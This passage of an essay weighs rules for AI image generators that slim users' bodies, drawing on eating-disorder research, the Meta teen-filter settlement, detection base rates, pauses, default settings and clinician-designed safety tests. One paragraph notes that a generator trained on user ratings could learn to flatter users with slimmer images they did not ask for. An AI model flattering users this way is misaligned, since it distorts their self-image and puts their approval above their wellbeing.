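American regulators have already tried to make this kind of distinction for teenagers. In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit with most of the states. The terms ban "cosmetic procedure" filters for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General. The definition, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF (2026), covers filters that idealize a face in ways that would otherwise take cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup. Filters that smooth the skin, imitate ordinary makeup, or turn the user into an elf or a puppy remain available.

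This definition allows only changes that a teenager could achieve. The eating-disorder experts worry about ideals that seem attainable, which suggests the opposite rule. The definition may still be sensible for faces, because a girl who tries to achieve the permitted look will probably just buy makeup. A similar rule for bodies would be much more dangerous, because it would prohibit proportions that no diet could produce but allow a moderately thinner body, which a girl might try to reach by eating less.

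The definition doesn't mention bodies, and fashions may already be changing in ways it doesn't cover. In NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026), the creative technologist Florencia Solari observes that the sculpted "Instagram face" is giving way to extreme thinness. Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old activist who says filters contributed to her eating disorder, worries most about the subtle edits that remain legal. She can dismiss an obviously artificial picture, but when people look only slightly edited, it is "a lot easier for me to go down that comparison path". This is her own experience, but it fits the suggestion that people more readily accept small improvements as real.

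Rules for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. The settlement allows the age checks that Meta buys from other companies to mistake up to 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. Those teenagers could keep the filters. EFF points out that the settlement doesn't limit how many adults may be mistaken for minors, although those adults can appeal. It also objects that age checks threaten everyone's privacy and anonymity, and that the settlement gives parents, instead of teenagers, control over many settings.

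The evidence that minors react more strongly to idealized images is mixed, so it isn't enough on its own to justify special rules. The better argument is about responsibility, since societies routinely stop children from taking risks that adults may choose for themselves. A 14-year-old loses less by waiting a few years for a slimmer portrait than by developing anorexia, which justifies refusing to slim a minor's body even if the danger is uncertain. A company could ask for proof of age only when someone requests a body edit, because this argument doesn't justify checking the age of everyone who wants an image.

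### Signs of illness and repeated requests

An image generator built into a chatbot may be able to use the conversation as well as the photograph. If a user has just written that she is afraid to eat dinner, the chatbot could decline to make her look thinner and instead respond to her fear. This would focus the safeguard on the people most likely to need it.

But recognizing them is difficult. Clinicians use a patient's history, tone and body language, most of which are unavailable to a chatbot. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which automated tools for detecting thinspiration often misread its sentiment, compared with experts. They also describe an early version of a therapeutic chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they wrote. Some users wrote that they appreciated how visible their bones were. Clinicians noticed this when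 they read the conversations, and the team changed the design.

Even a fairly accurate detector would flag many healthy people, because most users are healthy. The share of flagged users who really have an eating disorder is:

(p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

*p* is the share of all the users who are ill, *s* is the share of ill users the detector flags, and *f* is the share of healthy users it flags by mistake. Suppose 10,000 people ask for slimming edits and 500 of them are ill. If *s* is 80 percent and *f* is 10 percent, the detector flags 400 ill people and 950 healthy ones, so about 30 percent of the flags are correct. It also misses 100 people who are ill. (These numbers are invented.)

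Whether 950 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the users who are wrongly flagged. If the chatbot asks what the picture is for, or suggests leaving the body unchanged, a healthy user loses a few seconds. If the company suspends her account or records that she may have an eating disorder, the harm is much greater.

Looking for patterns over weeks would catch some people who reveal little in any one conversation, but the company would have to store more sensitive data. Such data can also reach other people. Under the Meta settlement, parents who supervise a teenager's account will be notified of repeated searches related to eating disorders, EFF reports. Some parents will get their child help sooner, but some teenagers may stop searching for help because they know their parents will hear about it. A generator could avoid much of this problem by using only what a person has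 written in the current conversation and keeping no record of any inference about her health.

Slowing down repeated requests requires less guesswork about the user, because the generator would only need to count edits, not determine the reasons for them. After several slimming edits of the same person, it could impose a pause or offer a different kind of edit. This wouldn't affect people making posters or logos. With a pause, a person would see fewer idealized pictures in one sitting and would find it harder to produce dozens of versions and keep the one that motivated her most.

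The evidence for pauses is indirect. In one study, the negative effects of social media posts accumulated as people browsed, so stopping sooner might help. But a person absorbed in editing images of her body could wait out the pause or open another app. The settlement requires Meta to interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and the results may eventually show whether interruptions change behavior. EFF argues that people of all ages should have access to such tools and control over them. An image generator could let adults set their own pauses in advance, perhaps while they are feeling well.

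### Defaults, labels and offers of help

Many objections to refusals do not apply to a rule that a generator must never slim a body unless someone asks. If a user wants a dog added to a photograph of herself, her waist should stay the same. The rule prevents only unrequested slimming, so adults who want to look slimmer can still ask for it and have no new reason to switch to another app. It also requires no judgment about anyone's health or age.

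Image generators tend to reproduce conventional ideals, but it is not known how often they slim bodies without being asked, or how much harm this does. A rule against unrequested slimming has so few drawbacks that even a small benefit would justify it. The main obstacle may be commercial. People tend to like slightly flattering pictures of themselves, so a developer who trains a generator on users' ratings could unintentionally train it to flatter them.

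"Make me look better" is harder to handle because the user hasn't mentioned her body. A generator could treat this as a request about lighting, sharpness and color, and change her body only if she then asked for that. Some users would find the extra step annoying, but it would leave the decision to them and avoid implying that looking better means being thinner.

Labels are also easy to add, but in experiments they have done little to protect viewers. Longer warnings may not help either. Winecoff and Klyman note that people with eating disorders often process information in biased ways, so they may not read a caveat as its writers intended. A label still makes sense when someone posts a portrait she has generated, mainly because her followers have a right to know that it is artificial.

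Offers of help have had a mixed reception. Chancellor's team suggested that Instagram let people search for the restricted terms but show them links to support organizations. Some of the people Feuston and colleagues interviewed resented such links. One woman felt "insulted" when she received a helpline number after losing an account she had kept for nearly a decade. Much of her anger may have come from receiving the number in place of something she valued. A generator that offers a link while continuing the conversation might do better, but that needs testing with the people who would receive it.

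### Tests designed with clinicians

These rules will work as intended only if someone checks how a generator applies them. OpenAI warns that when developers turn broad safety goals into specific rules, they can leave gaps, enforce the rules inconsistently or filter too much. A useful test would therefore count both the harmful pictures a generator allows and the harmless ones it refuses.

The test could use photographs of synthetic people, so no patient would need to take part. Testers would make the same request for an invented person and for an uploaded photograph, to find out whether personalization changes the response. They would also ask for edits unrelated to the body and measure whether the body changed anyway. Some conversations would continue over many turns, because a picture that is acceptable on its own may not be acceptable as the twentieth in a series. Clinicians would judge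 the difficult results.

Winecoff and Klyman recommend designing such evaluations with both clinicians and people who are well established in recovery, who may recognize risks that other testers miss. They also warn that publishing the full tests could show people how to obtain harmful content. A company can withhold the prompts and still publish its failure rates and the general categories it tested.

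Safety tests need a large set of prompts specifically about eating disorders, because a small set can't rule out a high failure rate. A generator that passes all 20 prompts in a category could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. If it passes all 300 prompts in a larger set, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent.

### Six difficult requests

A rule that sounds reasonable for Dana can produce strange results for someone else. The table compares a blanket refusal with the two limits described above, on how much a body changes and on how thin it becomes.

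| Request | Refuse all slimming | Limit the change and the result |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper wants to see clothes on her own body | Allowed | Allowed |
| A patient wants to picture herself after weight-loss surgery | Refused | Probably refused, because the change is large |
| A transgender person wants to picture their transition | Refused if any part of the body becomes slimmer | Depends on how the generator measures the change |
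| An adult wants a picture of a fitness goal | Refused if slimmer, allowed if more muscular | Allowed if moderate |
| A therapist wants to show a patient at a healthy weight | Allowed | Allowed, unless the limit also applies to weight gain |
| A 15-year-old wants to look thinner | Refused | Allowed if moderate |

A shopper who uses an image generator to see herself in a dress needs only the default, which is to leave her body unchanged. If the generator also slims her, the dress may not fit when it arrives, and she may feel worse about her body.

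For the surgery patient, a large change can be realistic, and a limit based only on the size of the change does more harm than good. But a general-purpose generator has no medical basis for predicting her result, and a picture that is too flattering could leave her disappointed. Her clinic could use a separate tool in which the surgeon sets the range of likely outcomes. A company could allow this under a contract with the clinic without making the same edits available to everyone.

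The transgender person may want a different shape without wanting to be thinner. Refusing the picture because it narrows a waist or a jaw would mistake a request about gender for one about weight. But Winecoff and Klyman report that transgender people have a higher risk of eating disorders, and warn that "before and after" pictures with unrealistic expectations of gender-affirming care could make them more dissatisfied. A generator could respect the request without adding a thin ideal by changing the features the person asks about and keeping their overall size roughly the same.

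The case for allowing personalized images is strongest for adults with a fitness goal, since face-swapped videos helped people exercise in a small trial. But the same image could encourage someone who already exercises compulsively, and it is rarely possible to tell the two people apart from a single request. A moderate limit and a pause after many versions seem more proportionate than a refusal. The limit should cover extreme muscularity as well as extreme thinness, or it will do little for people who pursue muscular ideals.

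A therapist might ask for a picture of a patient with anorexia at a healthy weight, which could support her treatment. Without the therapist, the patient could use a picture that may look the same as a warning against gaining weight. If a system refuses all body images whenever someone mentions an eating disorder, it will block the therapeutic picture when the therapist explains the diagnosis. Signs of illness should therefore make a generator more reluctant to produce images of thinner bodies, rather than images of bodies in general. The therapist would still need the patient's consent to upload her photograph.

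The generator should not give the teenager the thinner picture. How it refuses matters almost as much, because a message that her body is unsuitable could leave her feeling as Grace did. The generator could instead display a message that it doesn't reshape the body of anyone under 18, and offer to change the setting or the light. She may then turn to a less restrictive service. According to NPR, for example, TikTok restricts beauty filters for minors, but Snapchat doesn't.

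### Acting on a warning or waiting for proof

Meta faced this choice over beauty filters several years before image generators became common. According to testimony reported by Education Week (2026), it had temporarily disabled filters that seemed to promote cosmetic surgery, and it consulted 18 experts, all of whom raised concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lifted the ban anyway. In a deposition reported by Fortune (2026), he said the anecdotes people cited were not "actually clear evidence that this was going to be harmful". *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Meta considered a complete ban "paternalistic", so it compromised by allowing such filters but no longer making or recommending them itself.

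The courts have not settled who was right. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said filters had contributed to her distorted view of her body. But her lawyers also attacked endless scrolling, constant notifications and autoplaying videos, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), so the verdict isn't a finding about filters alone. The Free Speech Center reports that Meta later accepted the ban for teenagers and said it made sense whether or not competitors followed.

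For image generators, a rough calculation shows what each side has to assume. Refusing a type of picture does more good than harm if:

v × h × e > (1 − v) × b

Refusing a type of request prevents at least as much harm as it causes when *v* × *e* × *h* ≥ (1 − *v*) × *b*, where *v* is the share of requests that come from vulnerable people, *h* is the harm the picture would do to one of them, *e* is the share of that harm the refusal prevents, and *b* is what each of the other users loses. If *v* is 5 percent and *e* is only 20 percent because most of the vulnerable users go elsewhere, *h* must be at least 95 times *b*. If *e* is 60 percent, *h* must be at least about 32 times *b*.

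Someone who favors precaution must assume that a picture can seriously worsen an illness in at least a few people, and that refusing to make the picture stops some of them from getting one. The first assumption is plausible, because eating disorders can be fatal and a holiday portrait is a small thing to lose. The second is much less certain. If people can get the picture from another app in a minute, the case for refusing is weaker, but so is the objection to refusing, since a healthy adult who is refused loses very little.

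Someone who prefers to wait must assume that little harm will occur in the meantime and that better evidence will arrive. This position is reasonable because studies of self-images are few and contradictory. Soman and colleagues found none that directly measured positive body image, such as appreciation of one's body, so researchers may be overlooking benefits. A badly designed restriction can also outlast the technology it was written for by years.

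But researchers may never get proof about the people who matter most, because the decisive experiments would be unethical. Companies also hold most of the data on how people use generators. A company that demands proof before acting, but keeps the data that could provide it to itself, can delay action indefinitely.

The choice is easier for measures that have few drawbacks and are simple to reverse. Not slimming people's bodies by default needs hardly any evidence of harm to justify it, and refusing to slim minors needs only a moderate amount. Banning all slimming edits by adults would need far more evidence than anyone has. For the measures in between, a company can collect evidence while it acts. It could introduce a pause after repeated slimming edits for a randomly chosen half of adult accounts and compare how many such edits each half requests over the following months. Volunteers in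 both halves could answer questions about their body image and say whether they had used other apps instead. Independent researchers should analyze the results, since the company would have a financial interest in finding that the pause made no difference.
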